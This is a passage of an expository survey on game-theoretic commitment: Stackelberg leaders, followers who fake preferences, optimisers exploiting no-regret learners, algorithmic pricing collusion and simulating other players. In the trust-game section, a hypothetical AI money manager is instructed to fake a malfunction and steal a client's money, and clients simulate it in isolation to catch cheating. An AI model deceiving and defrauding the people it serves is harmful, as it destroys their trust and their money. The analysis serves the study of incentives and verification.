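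Each percentage point of distance from the switching point lowers the row player's payoff by 0.01, while causing a switch lowers it by 2. Moving a point closer is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a switch by less than half a percentage point. A row player who thinks the switching point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55 should commit to 0.45, because each further point would raise the chance of a switch by ten percentage points.

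*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) formalizes this margin. The follower may choose any reply that earns it within some amount δ of its best one, and the leader picks the commitment that does best against whichever of those replies is worst for the leader. In the U/D game, R beats L by 1 − 2p for the follower. If δ is 0.1, the row player has to keep p just below 0.45 to rule out L. It then earns about 2.45, which is lower by half of δ than it could earn without the margin. Once δ reaches 1, the row player can't rule out L even if it always plays D, and the best it can guarantee is 1, by playing U.

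### When no adjustment can steer the reply

Committing slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent doesn't help a leader whose follower earns the same from two replies whatever the leader does. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, point out that a defender that can't assign its resources freely can face such an attacker.

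Suppose one patrol can guard either two neighbouring buildings, A and B, or a third building, C. The attacker gains 1 from attacking an unguarded building and nothing from attacking a guarded one. The defender loses 1 if A is attacked while unguarded, 10 if B is and 4 if C is. Since the patrol always covers A and B together, they are worth the same to the attacker whatever the defender does. If the patrol splits its time evenly between the pair and C, all three buildings are worth the same to the attacker. The standard theory assumes that the attacker then breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing A, so the defender loses 0.5 on average. But the attacker might choose B, and then the defender loses 5 on average.

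The defender can do better by guarding the pair slightly more than half the time. The attacker then strictly prefers C, and the defender loses about 2. Guo and colleagues call the best outcome a leader can bring about this way an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, and show one always exists.

A leader with several followers can count even less on a favourable reply. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that a single indifferent follower might choose the reply the leader prefers, but argues that a group has less reason to, since all of them may be worse off in the leader's preferred equilibrium than in another. Its leader therefore plans for the equilibrium that is worst for itself.

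### Learning what to commit to

A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try out commitments and watch the replies. *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) is an early study of this approach.

In the U/D game, the row player only needs to find the switching point. Suppose it is 0.476. The row player tries p = 0 and sees R, tries p = 1 and sees L, then keeps trying the midpoint of the remaining range. After ten rounds, it knows the column player switches somewhere between 0.473 and 0.477, so it commits to p = 0.473 and earns about 2.47 a round from then on. It averaged only 1.65 a round while learning, because the column player answered L in four of the ten trials. A row player who committed to D from the start would have earned 2 a round, and the learner's total exceeds that player's only from the eighteenth round.

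When the leader has more than two actions, it must map regions of its possible mixtures rather than find a single switching point. Within each region, one reply is the follower's best. The algorithm in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) tries a random mixture outside the regions it has already mapped and observes the reply. It provisionally treats this reply as best everywhere, tests the corners of the space, and cuts the region back where the follower replies differently. Once the map is finished, the leader can choose the best point in each region, as it would if it had known the payoffs.

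The work grows quickly with the number of the leader's actions. In general, one region has at most 252 corners when each side has five actions and at most 184,756 when each has ten. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* showed that no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth, even against a single follower whose payoffs never change.

Trials can also do harm. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) presents a method for a defender that starts with no information and learns from how attackers respond to its randomised deployments. Every observation is an attack. A park service that loses animals every week may be able to accept that, but an airport can't.

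A follower may also reply inconsistently because it is still learning. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023), the follower acts on forecasts of the leader's actions instead of seeing the leader's odds. The paper assumes only that these forecasts are calibrated, meaning that an action forecast at 70% occurs about 70% of the time. The follower's replies are only approximately best, so the leader has to learn from inexact replies and then keep a margin for forecasting errors.

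### When the follower keeps changing

In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study a leader that meets a follower of a randomly drawn type in every round, where a type is a full set of payoffs. Earlier studies assumed that the leader knew the payoffs of every possible type but not how often each type occurred. Bollini and colleagues drop the assumption that the leader knows the payoffs, and their result depends on what the leader sees at the end of each round.

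If the leader sees only the follower's action, then for any learning algorithm there are games with only a few actions and types in which the leader's losses grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. In these games, the leader earns something only in one tiny region of its mixed strategies, where every type of follower plays the one action that benefits the leader. Outside that region, the replies look the same wherever the region is, so the leader can only search region by region. If the payoffs are 32-bit numbers, the losses can be on the order of 2^64.

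This is a worst case, constructed so that a near miss gives no hint. In the U/D game, every reply narrows the search. A leader that can secure a decent payoff without searching, as the row player can with D, also has little need to look for a commitment that is hard to find. But the result means a leader can't assume it will eventually learn its best commitment from behaviour alone.

If the leader also learns each follower's type afterwards, as police might after an arrest, its total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Playing a hundred times as many rounds therefore makes the average loss per round ten times smaller. The algorithm estimates how common each type is, maps the regions for the common types, discards clearly inferior commitments, and repeats with half the error tolerance. Its running time still grows exponentially with the leader's number of actions.

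### Followers who fake their preferences

All these methods assume that the follower answers honestly. In the U/D game, however, the column player can do better by answering L whenever p is above 0.1, as though L against U were worth 9 to it. The row player then concludes that the switching point is 0.1 and commits there, so the column player earns 0.9 a round instead of 0.5. The column player loses something during the trials, since at p = 0.25 L earns it 0.25 and R would have earned it 0.75, but it recovers this within a few rounds.

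*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and no others, since the leader can always secure that much. The follower does this by acting as though it would answer every more ambitious commitment with a reply that hurts the leader. It can quickly compute fake payoffs that bring about its favourite among these outcomes, or one as close to that favourite as it likes. In the U/D game the follower's favourite is D and R, so the row player gets what a plain commitment to D would bring and gains nothing by randomising.

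*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) shows that a follower can find the best false payoffs to present without knowing the leader's payoffs. It does this by repeatedly checking which commitments the leader would make in response to different false payoffs. This is most practical where one leader sets its terms separately for many followers.

A security game in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example of the damage. A defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if the target it attacks is guarded.

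| | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker answers honestly | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attacker pretends that A is worth 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases the attacker strikes A. The defender loses 0.5, as it would in equilibrium against an attacker who couldn't see the odds, so the pretence wipes out the defender's whole gain from being watched. The attacker has in effect claimed that the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind an attacker can always get its best result by leading the defender to its maximin strategy, which the defender could have computed without learning anything about the attacker.

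To fix this, they have the defender commit to a published rule that says what it will do after each thing it might learn. Suppose the rule is to guard B only 49% of the time whenever even odds seem best. An attacker who falsely claims to value the targets equally must then strike B to be consistent with that claim, and gains 0.51. It would gain 0.75 by being honest, so it no longer benefits from lying.

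The remedy depends on the attacker keeping up the pretence, because an attacker who drops it at the last moment can strike A and gain 1.5. Gan and colleagues set this possibility aside because the defender would notice the change and the interaction would become more complicated. That is reasonable for a poacher who returns every month, but much less so for a terrorist who needs to succeed only once.

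*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to general games, where the leader publishes a menu with one strategy for each type that the follower might appear to be. In its example with two types of poacher, a defender averages almost 0.25 with a well-designed menu, but 0 if it learns naively or uses the best single strategy for both types. Unless P = NP, no fast method can find a menu close to the best in every game. The problem becomes manageable if the leader may randomise over the strategies on the menu and requires that every type prefer to answer honestly.

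They also describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which both sides gain from deception. Each player is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the follower convincingly pretends to like mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating, and each loses 1 instead of 2. The follower has to keep cooperating even though it would rather defect. A follower that maintains a pretence has therefore also committed itself to a rule for responding to the leader.

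A leader can also avoid manipulation by not asking the follower about its payoffs. If the leader has a rough idea of them, it can choose a strategy that works for all the plausible ones, as the row player does by staying back from the edge. Gan, Guo and their co-authors note that such strategies are immune to faking but earn the leader less than it could get with an honest follower.

### Committing before the facts are in

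Even a leader that knows the follower perfectly may not know what conditions will be when its commitment takes effect. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) compares committing early, which lets a firm influence its rivals, with waiting, which lets it respond to demand, in a market with few sellers. Waiting is better when demand is uncertain enough.

In von Stackelberg's duopoly, whether a firm should commit or wait depends on how uncertain demand is. Suppose the price equals a demand level minus total output, and the demand level is equally likely to be 120 + s or 120 − s. One firm can fix its output before either firm learns the level, or wait until both know it and then choose at the same time as its rival. If it commits, its best output is 60 and it earns 1,800 on average whatever s is, because its gains when demand is high cancel its losses when demand is low.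 If it waits, each firm produces a third of the actual demand level and earns 1,600 + s²/9 on average, so waiting is better when s is above about 42.

| Swing in demand (s) | Fixes an output of 60 in advance | Waits and chooses with its rival | Commits to produce half the demand level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,912.5 |
| 42 | 1,800 | 1,796 | 2,020.5 |
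| 60 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,250 |

Commitment is better if demand swings by less than about 42, or 35% of its average. This threshold is lower for a firm with higher costs than its rival, because the firm has less to gain from leading. If each unit costs it 12 more to make, the threshold falls to about 34.

The last column of the table shows a firm that commits to a rule instead of a number. It will produce half of whatever the demand level turns out to be. The rival sees the rule and the demand level before it chooses, and replies as it would to any leader. The firm gets the full benefit of leading at every level of demand, and does better than under either alternative however much demand varies. A policy that depends on events therefore avoids the disadvantage of committing early, provided that it specifies the events in advance and both sides can see which one has occurred.

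Both conditions can fail. Suppose the demand level is 120 and an unforeseen tax adds 60 to both firms' cost per unit. The rule still makes the leader produce 60, so the rival shuts down, the price is 60 and the leader earns nothing. Two firms free to adjust would have earned 400 each. A clause allowing the leader to revise its output if circumstances change would prevent this, but it would also give the leader an excuse to cut its output after the rival has chosen, which the commitment was meant to rule out. The same problem arises if only the leader can see demand, because it would often be tempted to report demand as lower than it is.

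Conditions that the other side controls are even less reliable. A follower can fake its own preferences, though a rival can't fake the level of demand in the whole market, so a rule that depends on a follower's preferences has to make honesty the follower's best choice.

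## What does a learning agent lose to an opponent that knows how it learns?

An agent that adapts in private hides its next move, but it often follows a learning rule that anyone can look up. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reports that sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon use algorithms to make decisions, and that many marketplaces offer such algorithms as a product. A rival that knows which algorithm a seller uses can plan around it.

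Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, model this situation as a game that two players repeat for T rounds. The learner chooses each action by a rule based on the earlier rounds. The optimiser knows the learner's payoffs and the kind of rule it uses, and plans its moves to earn as much as possible over all T rounds.

### Regret and swap regret

Researchers judge learning rules by regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it could have earned in hindsight. Let a(t) and b(t) be the actions of the optimiser and the learner in round t, and let u(a, b) be the learner's payoff. After T rounds:

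- regret = the maximum over b of Σ u(a(t), b), minus Σ u(a(t), b(t))
- swap regret = the maximum over π of Σ u(a(t), π(b(t))), minus Σ u(a(t), b(t))

A learner's regret is the total that the best single action would have earned over the same rounds, minus the learner's own total. Suppose the column player in the U/D game has faced U in 60 rounds and D in 40, and has earned 55. Playing L every time would have earned 60, so its regret is 5. Swap regret is measured against the total the learner would have earned under the best list of replacements π, where a replacement might be "play L wherever you played R". Whatever the optimiser does, a no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. A no-swap-regret learner has the stronger guarantee that its swap regret per round shrinks to zero.

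The standard no-regret rule is multiplicative weights. It gives each action a weight of (1 + ε)^(G/h), where G is the total the action would have earned so far, h is the largest possible payoff in a round, and ε sets the learning speed. It plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. In the U/D game with ε = 0.1, a column player using this rule plays R 72% of the time after 10 U's and 20 D's, and almost every time after 100 U's and 200 D's. With k actions and a well-chosen ε, the rule's regret over T rounds is at most 2h√(T ln k).

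The randomness is essential because an opponent that can predict each action can make that action earn 0 and every other action earn 1. Hartline proves that any deterministic rule can therefore suffer a regret of at least half a unit per round when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a class of learning rules that Deng and colleagues call mean-based. Over T rounds, a mean-based rule mostly plays actions whose total payoff so far is at or near the best. If an action's total trails the best by more than γT, the rule plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

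### The optimiser can always act as the leader

Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can earn close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. It can do this by playing its actions with the same probabilities in every round, set slightly to one side of the point where the learner is indifferent. Each wrong reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a learner with little regret can't make many wrong replies.

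Suppose the row player in the U/D game plays U 45% of the time for a million rounds, and the column player uses multiplicative weights. On average, L gives the column player 0.1 less per round than R. The column player's regret is at most about 1,665, so it can choose L in at most about 16,650 rounds, or 1.7% of them. The row player therefore averages at least 2.41, while the column player gets about 0.55, compared with 1 in equilibrium. In a longer game, the row player can play U closer to half the time and get closer to its Stackelberg value of 2.5.

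The row player never announced its odds, but the column player learned them from experience and became a follower. The proof does not cover learners that the row player cannot steer by adjusting its odds.

A no-regret learner is guaranteed to average at least about as much as its best single action would have earned against the optimiser's overall mix of actions, which is never less than its maximin payoff. In a zero-sum game, this guarantee prevents the optimiser from averaging more than its own maximin payoff, whatever order it plays its actions in.

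### A game in which the optimiser earns more

When interests overlap and the learner has at least three actions, the order can matter a lot. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game. The optimiser picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser prefers the outcome Bottom and Right, but the learner's best reply to Bottom is Middle. To make Right a best reply, the optimiser must play Top at least half the time, and it then earns at most 0 on average. If it plays Top more than about 91% of the time, the learner chooses Left and the optimiser earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

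Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. Hartline simplifies the analysis by assuming that the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser earns | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
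| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

The optimiser earns nothing in the first half, but it gives Middle a very bad record. Middle is the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half, yet needs all 500 rounds to make up its deficit. Left loses its small lead after 50 rounds, so the learner moves to Right and stays there. The optimiser averages 0.9 a round. Multiplicative weights would shift between actions more gradually, but in a long game the optimiser would lose only a small share of its payoff as a result.

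The learner earned 0 in total, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so its regret, the usual measure, is zero. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 a round by playing Middle wherever it played Right.

This plan depends on knowing when the game ends. If play continued after round 1,000, the optimiser could keep its 900 and earn about 0 a round by playing Top slightly more than half the time. To repeat the plan, it would have to rebuild Left's lead by playing Top for 4,500 rounds, losing 2 in each.

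Deng and colleagues treat the optimiser's search for the best plan as a navigation problem. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends only on the running total payoff of each of its actions, and each action by the optimiser moves these totals in a known direction. Deng and colleagues found no general way to compute the best route, but they conjecture that it either takes no more steps than the learner has actions or repeats a cycle of at most that many steps.

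### Keeping a separate record for each action

A no-swap-regret learner avoids the trap by judging each action on the rounds in which it played that action. Hartline describes a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each action. Each copy weights each round by the probability that the learner would play that copy's action.

In the example, the copy for Right learns almost nothing during the first 500 rounds. When the learner moves to Right, this copy soon learns that Middle earns 1 a round and Right earns 0, so the learner switches to Middle. The optimiser then loses 2 a round and ends up about 900 behind instead of 900 ahead.

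Deng and colleagues prove that no plan can beat the Stackelberg value against such a learner by more than a vanishing amount per round:

1. Group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the optimiser's actions occur with certain frequencies.
2. If the learner has almost no swap regret, its action in each group is close to a best response to those frequencies.
3. The optimiser's average payoff in the group is therefore about what it would earn by committing to those frequencies, which is at most the Stackelberg value.
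4. The optimiser's overall payoff is an average over the groups, so it can't be higher either.

The same cap applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions. Its only possible swaps are always playing L, always playing R, and exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so a learner with no regret also has no swap regret. In the U/D game, no sequence of moves can earn the row player much more than 2.5 a round against such a learner over a long game.

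The cap may not limit the optimiser's earnings for many rounds. Hartline gives an example in which the optimiser earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, for answering Up with Right, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0. But if the learner answers Up with Left half the time, it loses only 0.005 a round and the optimiser gains 0.5 a round. If the learner has tuned its rule for payoffs of up to 1, Blum and Mansour's construction with multiplicative weights guarantees a swap regret of 0.005 a round only after about 440,000 rounds.

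The cap also requires that the optimiser and the learner have the same information. Mark Braverman and three co-authors showed in 2018 that a seller can change an auction over time to take the whole gain from a bidder who has private information and uses a mean-based rule. Protecting learners with private information takes a stronger condition than no swap regret.

### Learners that favour what they have rarely tried

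Many learners see only the payoff of the action they played. A popular rule for them is UCB (upper confidence bound). In round t, it plays the action with the highest score, which is the action's average payoff so far plus c·√(ln t / N). N is the number of times the learner has tried the action, and c sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions.

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, show how an optimiser can trap such a learner. The optimiser first rewards one action until that action has a very high average reward. It then changes its play to exploit the learner, which keeps choosing the action until the average has fallen far enough to make it switch. They test this in a game where each side has two actions. We can call the optimiser's actions Bait and Take, and the learner's A and B.

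| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Take | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The optimiser plays Bait for about 1,000 rounds, which brings A's average close to 1, and then switches to Take. B is now the better reply, but A's average falls slowly and B still has a poor record from its single trial, so the learner keeps playing A for about 3,500 more rounds.

The trap works, but in this game it leaves the optimiser with less than its Stackelberg value. That value is 10/11, or about 0.91 a round, which the optimiser gets by playing Bait once in 11 rounds. Relative to this, it loses about 910 in total while baiting and gains only about 320 from the trap. Kocabay and colleagues prove that the optimiser beats its Stackelberg value when the gain from the trap exceeds the loss from baiting, but their own example doesn't meet this condition.

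The reported gain of about 55,000 over 200,000 rounds is measured against a leader who played Bait exactly 1/11 of the time. At those odds the learner is indifferent, and the leader averaged only 0.48 a round. The optimiser that set the trap averaged 0.75 after returning to those odds, but it would have averaged about 0.88 by playing Bait 11% of the time from the start. In random games with ten actions a side, the trap earned much less than the conventional leader did. A learner that monitored its payoffs for sudden drops escaped the trap after three rounds.

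UCB is poorly suited to playing against a strategic opponent. Its usual guarantee covers only payoffs that don't react to the learner. It is also deterministic, so an opponent that knows the algorithm and has seen every earlier round can predict the learner's next move.

### Which rule should a learner adopt?

So far the learner's rule has been fixed. But a learner that expects an optimiser to respond to its rule can choose the rule accordingly, just as a leader chooses odds. The best rule is sometimes one that the optimiser can manipulate.

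Suppose the optimiser in Deng and colleagues' game has two more actions, Share and Levy. Whatever the learner does, Share gives it a payoff of 0.5 and Levy gives it −0.5. One type of optimiser earns 0.5 from Share and 0 from Levy, and another earns 0 from Share and 0.5 from Levy. Both types have a Stackelberg value of 0.5 but can earn 0.9 by manipulating a mean-based learner. The table shows the learner's average payoff in a long game.

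| | Learner uses multiplicative weights | Learner uses a no-swap-regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that likes Share | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| Optimiser that likes Levy | about 0 | about −0.5 |

The no-swap-regret learner does better when the optimiser's fallback suits it, and worse when the fallback hurts it.

In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) study a learner that knows its own payoffs but not the optimiser's. A learning rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule earns the learner at least as much against every possible optimiser and clearly more against some.

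One way to compare learning rules is by their menus. Over a long game, each pair of actions occurs in some share of the rounds. A rule's menu is the set of all combinations of these shares that an optimiser could bring about, together with their averages. A learner that publishes its rule in effect offers this menu, and the optimiser picks the combination that gives it the highest payoff.

All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu. It contains every outcome in which the optimiser plays fixed odds and the learner plays its best reply, along with mixtures of these outcomes. Every other no-regret rule offers at least these outcomes, because an optimiser can always keep its odds fixed. Multiplicative weights may offer more, such as the outcome in the 1,000-round example, where Top meets Left 50% of the time, Bottom meets Left 5% and Bottom meets Right 45%. Extra outcomes can only help the optimiser,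 but they may help or hurt the learner.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, but that multiplicative weights and its close relatives are dominated in large classes of games. The rule that dominates them is often not a no-swap-regret rule. Infinitely many rules are Pareto-optimal. A no-regret rule whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when its menu has the same worst outcomes for the learner as the no-swap-regret menu.

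The test suggests that a learner with a guess about the optimiser's payoffs can design a rule by starting from the no-swap-regret menu and adding outcomes that would benefit both sides. If the guess is wrong, the learner keeps its no-regret guarantee. But a Pareto-optimal rule can still do badly against the particular optimiser the learner faces.

### High prices without threats

In pricing, a learner can profit from having a known rule. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) disputes the view, held by many economists, that pricing algorithms collude only if they threaten to punish a rival that cuts its price, and that high prices without threats mean some seller has failed to maximise its profit.

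In their basic model, two sellers with no costs offer the same product to a buyer who will pay up to 1 and chooses the cheaper seller. If both set their prices once, at the same time, they undercut each other until the price is close to 0. Suppose instead that one seller uses a no-regret rule over many rounds, and the other draws a random price between 0 and 1 each round, regardless of what its rival charges.

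Suppose a learner competes with a seller that picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the buyer takes the lower price. A learner that charges p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its rule therefore settles on a price of about 0.5, which earns it 0.25. The random seller makes a sale whenever its price is below 0.5 and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

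The second seller can do better by choosing its odds so that its price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 on average from any price in this range. A slight adjustment to the odds makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The second seller then undercuts the learner in about 63% of rounds and also earns about 0.37 on average. The buyer pays about 0.74, roughly three quarters of what a monopolist would charge.

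Numerical calculations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues with up to 200 possible prices agree with these figures, but the amounts they could prove are much smaller. For example, they prove only that random pricing earns the second seller about 0.01.

They also prove that the learner always shares in the gain. If the second seller earns an average of c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2. Its no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns about that much, so it has little reason to replace its rule.

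If the learner uses a no-swap-regret rule and the other seller sets its prices with its best fixed odds, their algorithms are approximately in equilibrium, meaning neither seller can gain much by switching algorithms. Neither makes a threat, because one seller's odds never respond to anything, so a law against algorithms that threaten rivals would not prevent these prices.

Prices do fall when both sellers are the same kind of learner, whether both have no swap regret, as earlier studies found, or both use mean-based no-regret rules. The proof for mean-based rules guarantees low prices only after an astronomically large number of rounds, even with 20 possible prices, so it gives little indication of how soon prices would fall in a real market. The models also assume that the buyer always buys at any price up to a fixed limit.

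### What a learner can keep secret

If the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs, hiding the learning rule offers little protection. Playing fixed odds works against every no-regret rule, so the column player in the U/D game ends up with about 0.5 whichever rule it uses. Secrecy can at most keep the optimiser from earning more than its Stackelberg value, and even that fails if the optimiser can roughly guess the rule. For example, playing Top and then Bottom works against every mean-based rule, and many of the most common no-regret rules are of this kind.

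Hiding its payoffs helps the learner more. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that no method lets an optimiser steer every no-regret learner without knowing the learner's payoffs. They construct two games that differ only in those payoffs. Whatever method the optimiser uses, in one of the two games some no-regret learner keeps it below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round.

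Faked preferences can have this effect in the U/D game. If the row player doesn't know whether the column player values L against U at 1 or 9, a column player with the lower value can act as if it had the higher one. The row player then plays U only 10% of the time and earns 2.1 instead of 2.5. Pretending lowers the column player's payoff only while the row player is testing it, so if the tests are brief, the column player's regret per round still goes to zero. If the row player keeps testing for a fixed share of the game, the row player loses heavily when the column player does have the higher value.

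Knowing something about the learning rule can remove this protection. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which the optimiser sees the learner's odds in each round:

- The learner has two actions, and after each round it shifts towards the one that would have paid more in that round. The optimiser can find the learner's switching point by trying different odds and watching which way the learner moves.
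- The learner uses stochastic mirror ascent, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, and the optimiser knows its settings. The size of each shift then reveals differences between the learner's payoffs.

Suppose a column player uses multiplicative weights with ε = 0.1 and h = 1, and starts with a 50% chance of playing L. The row player then plays U once. If L against U is worth 1 to the column player, the probability of L rises to 52.4%. If it is worth 0.5, the probability rises only to 51.2%. An optimiser that knows the learning rule can infer the payoff from this change, then choose the best probabilities for its own actions, with a small margin for error.

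Secrecy therefore protects a learner only while the optimiser can't guess its rule, because an optimiser that knows the rule can infer the learner's payoffs. Learning better can also make those payoffs easier to infer. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by William Brown and colleagues that an optimiser can learn to steer a learner whose regret stays low over every stretch of the game, not just over the game as a whole. Such a learner can't act for long as if its payoffs were different.

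A learner can make its updates harder to interpret by adding random noise. In Zhang and colleagues' mirror ascent example, the optimiser overcomes this by repeating each action many times and averaging the results. The noise makes this testing take longer, but it still takes up only a small share of the rounds in a long enough game.

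## Who gains when one agent can simulate the other?

An agent facing a computer program may not need many rounds to learn how the program will act, because it can simulate the program by running a copy first. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to simulate the other. The simulation reveals the exact action the other player will take, and the simulating player then plays its best response.

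### The trust game

A client has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A firm offers an AI money manager that could turn the money into $150,000, and the two would split the profit evenly. But the firm may have instructed the program to fake a malfunction and steal all the money. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the client's first.

| | Manager is honest | Manager cheats |
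|---|---|---|
| Client trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Client walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If there is any chance that the client will trust the manager, the firm does better by having the manager cheat. The client expects this and walks out, so neither side earns anything.

Now suppose that the firm shares some of its source code, and the client can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the manager in an isolated environment and see whether it will cheat. The manager either can't tell that it is being simulated or can't react to it. After the simulation, the client trusts an honest manager and earns $18,000 after the fee, or walks away from a cheating one and loses only the fee.

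If the manager were always honest, the client would save the fee and trust it blindly, and the firm would then want it to cheat. Both sides therefore have to randomise:

1. Let d be the probability that the manager cheats. Blind trust earns the client 25(1 − d) − 100d on average, and simulating earns it 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when 100d = 7, so the manager cheats 7% of the time.
2. Let s be the probability that the client simulates. An honest manager earns the firm 25 either way. A cheating one earns it 150 if the client trusts blindly and nothing if the client simulates. These are equal when 150(1 − s) = 25, so the client simulates with probability 5/6.
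3. The client earns 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 on average, and the firm earns 25.

Compared with walking out, the client gains $16,250 and the firm gains $25,000. The firm gets away with stealing in only about 1.2% of cases, because this happens only when the client trusts blindly and the manager cheats at the same time.

Simulation makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the original equilibrium also survives. If the client expects the manager to cheat at least 72% of the time, simulating isn't worth $7,000, so the client walks out. The firm then has nothing to gain from making the manager more honest.

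### How the cost changes the outcome

The same calculation works for other costs. The table shows the equilibrium with simulation wherever one exists, again in thousands of dollars.

| Cost of simulating | Manager cheats | Client simulates | Client's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client is paid 1 | Never | Always | 26 | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
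| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| More than 20 | At least 20% | Never | 0 | 0 |

The client simulates equally often whether simulation costs 1 or 15. It must simulate just often enough to keep the firm indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the firm's payoffs don't depend on what the client pays. The cost instead affects how often the manager cheats.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the cost of simulating rises, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's probabilities change linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium jumps. Whenever the simulator simulates only some of the time, the information is worth exactly what it costs. In the trust game, simulating saves the client 100 whenever the manager would have cheated, so at a cost of 7 the manager must cheat 7% of the time.

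If simulation is too expensive, nobody uses it and the game is unchanged. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, it always does so, and the simulated player becomes a leader that commits to a single action. This helps both players in the trust game but hurts the simulator in another game.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always prefers L, so the row player chooses D and earns 2. If the row player always simulates, the column player chooses R instead, because it knows the row player will see this and answer with U. The column player's payoff rises from 1 to 2, and the row player's falls from 2 to 1. The row player would be better off without the ability to simulate, even though using it is optional.

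A small simulation cost doesn't solve the problem. If simulating costs 0.1, the original equilibrium still exists, but so does one in which the row player simulates half the time and earns only 0.95. If the row player is paid even a tiny amount to simulate, the original equilibrium disappears, because simulating is then its best choice whatever the column player does.

Simulation reliably helps both sides when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one where both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a single action. They prove that, apart from some cases with ties, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it, as long as the cost of simulation is low enough. Earlier studies of followers who pay to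 see a leader's move examined whether the leader keeps its advantage, not whether both sides gain.

### Conflict and privacy

In zero-sum games, only the simulator can gain. It can always secure its old payoff by not simulating, and the fee for simulating goes to neither player, so anything it gains must come from the other player. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first player 1, and otherwise the first pays the second 1. Without simulation, both pick at random and the first player loses 0.8 on average. If the first player can simulate the second for a fee of 0.5, it does so every time and earns 0.5 after the fee, while the second player goes from winning 0.8 on average to losing 1.

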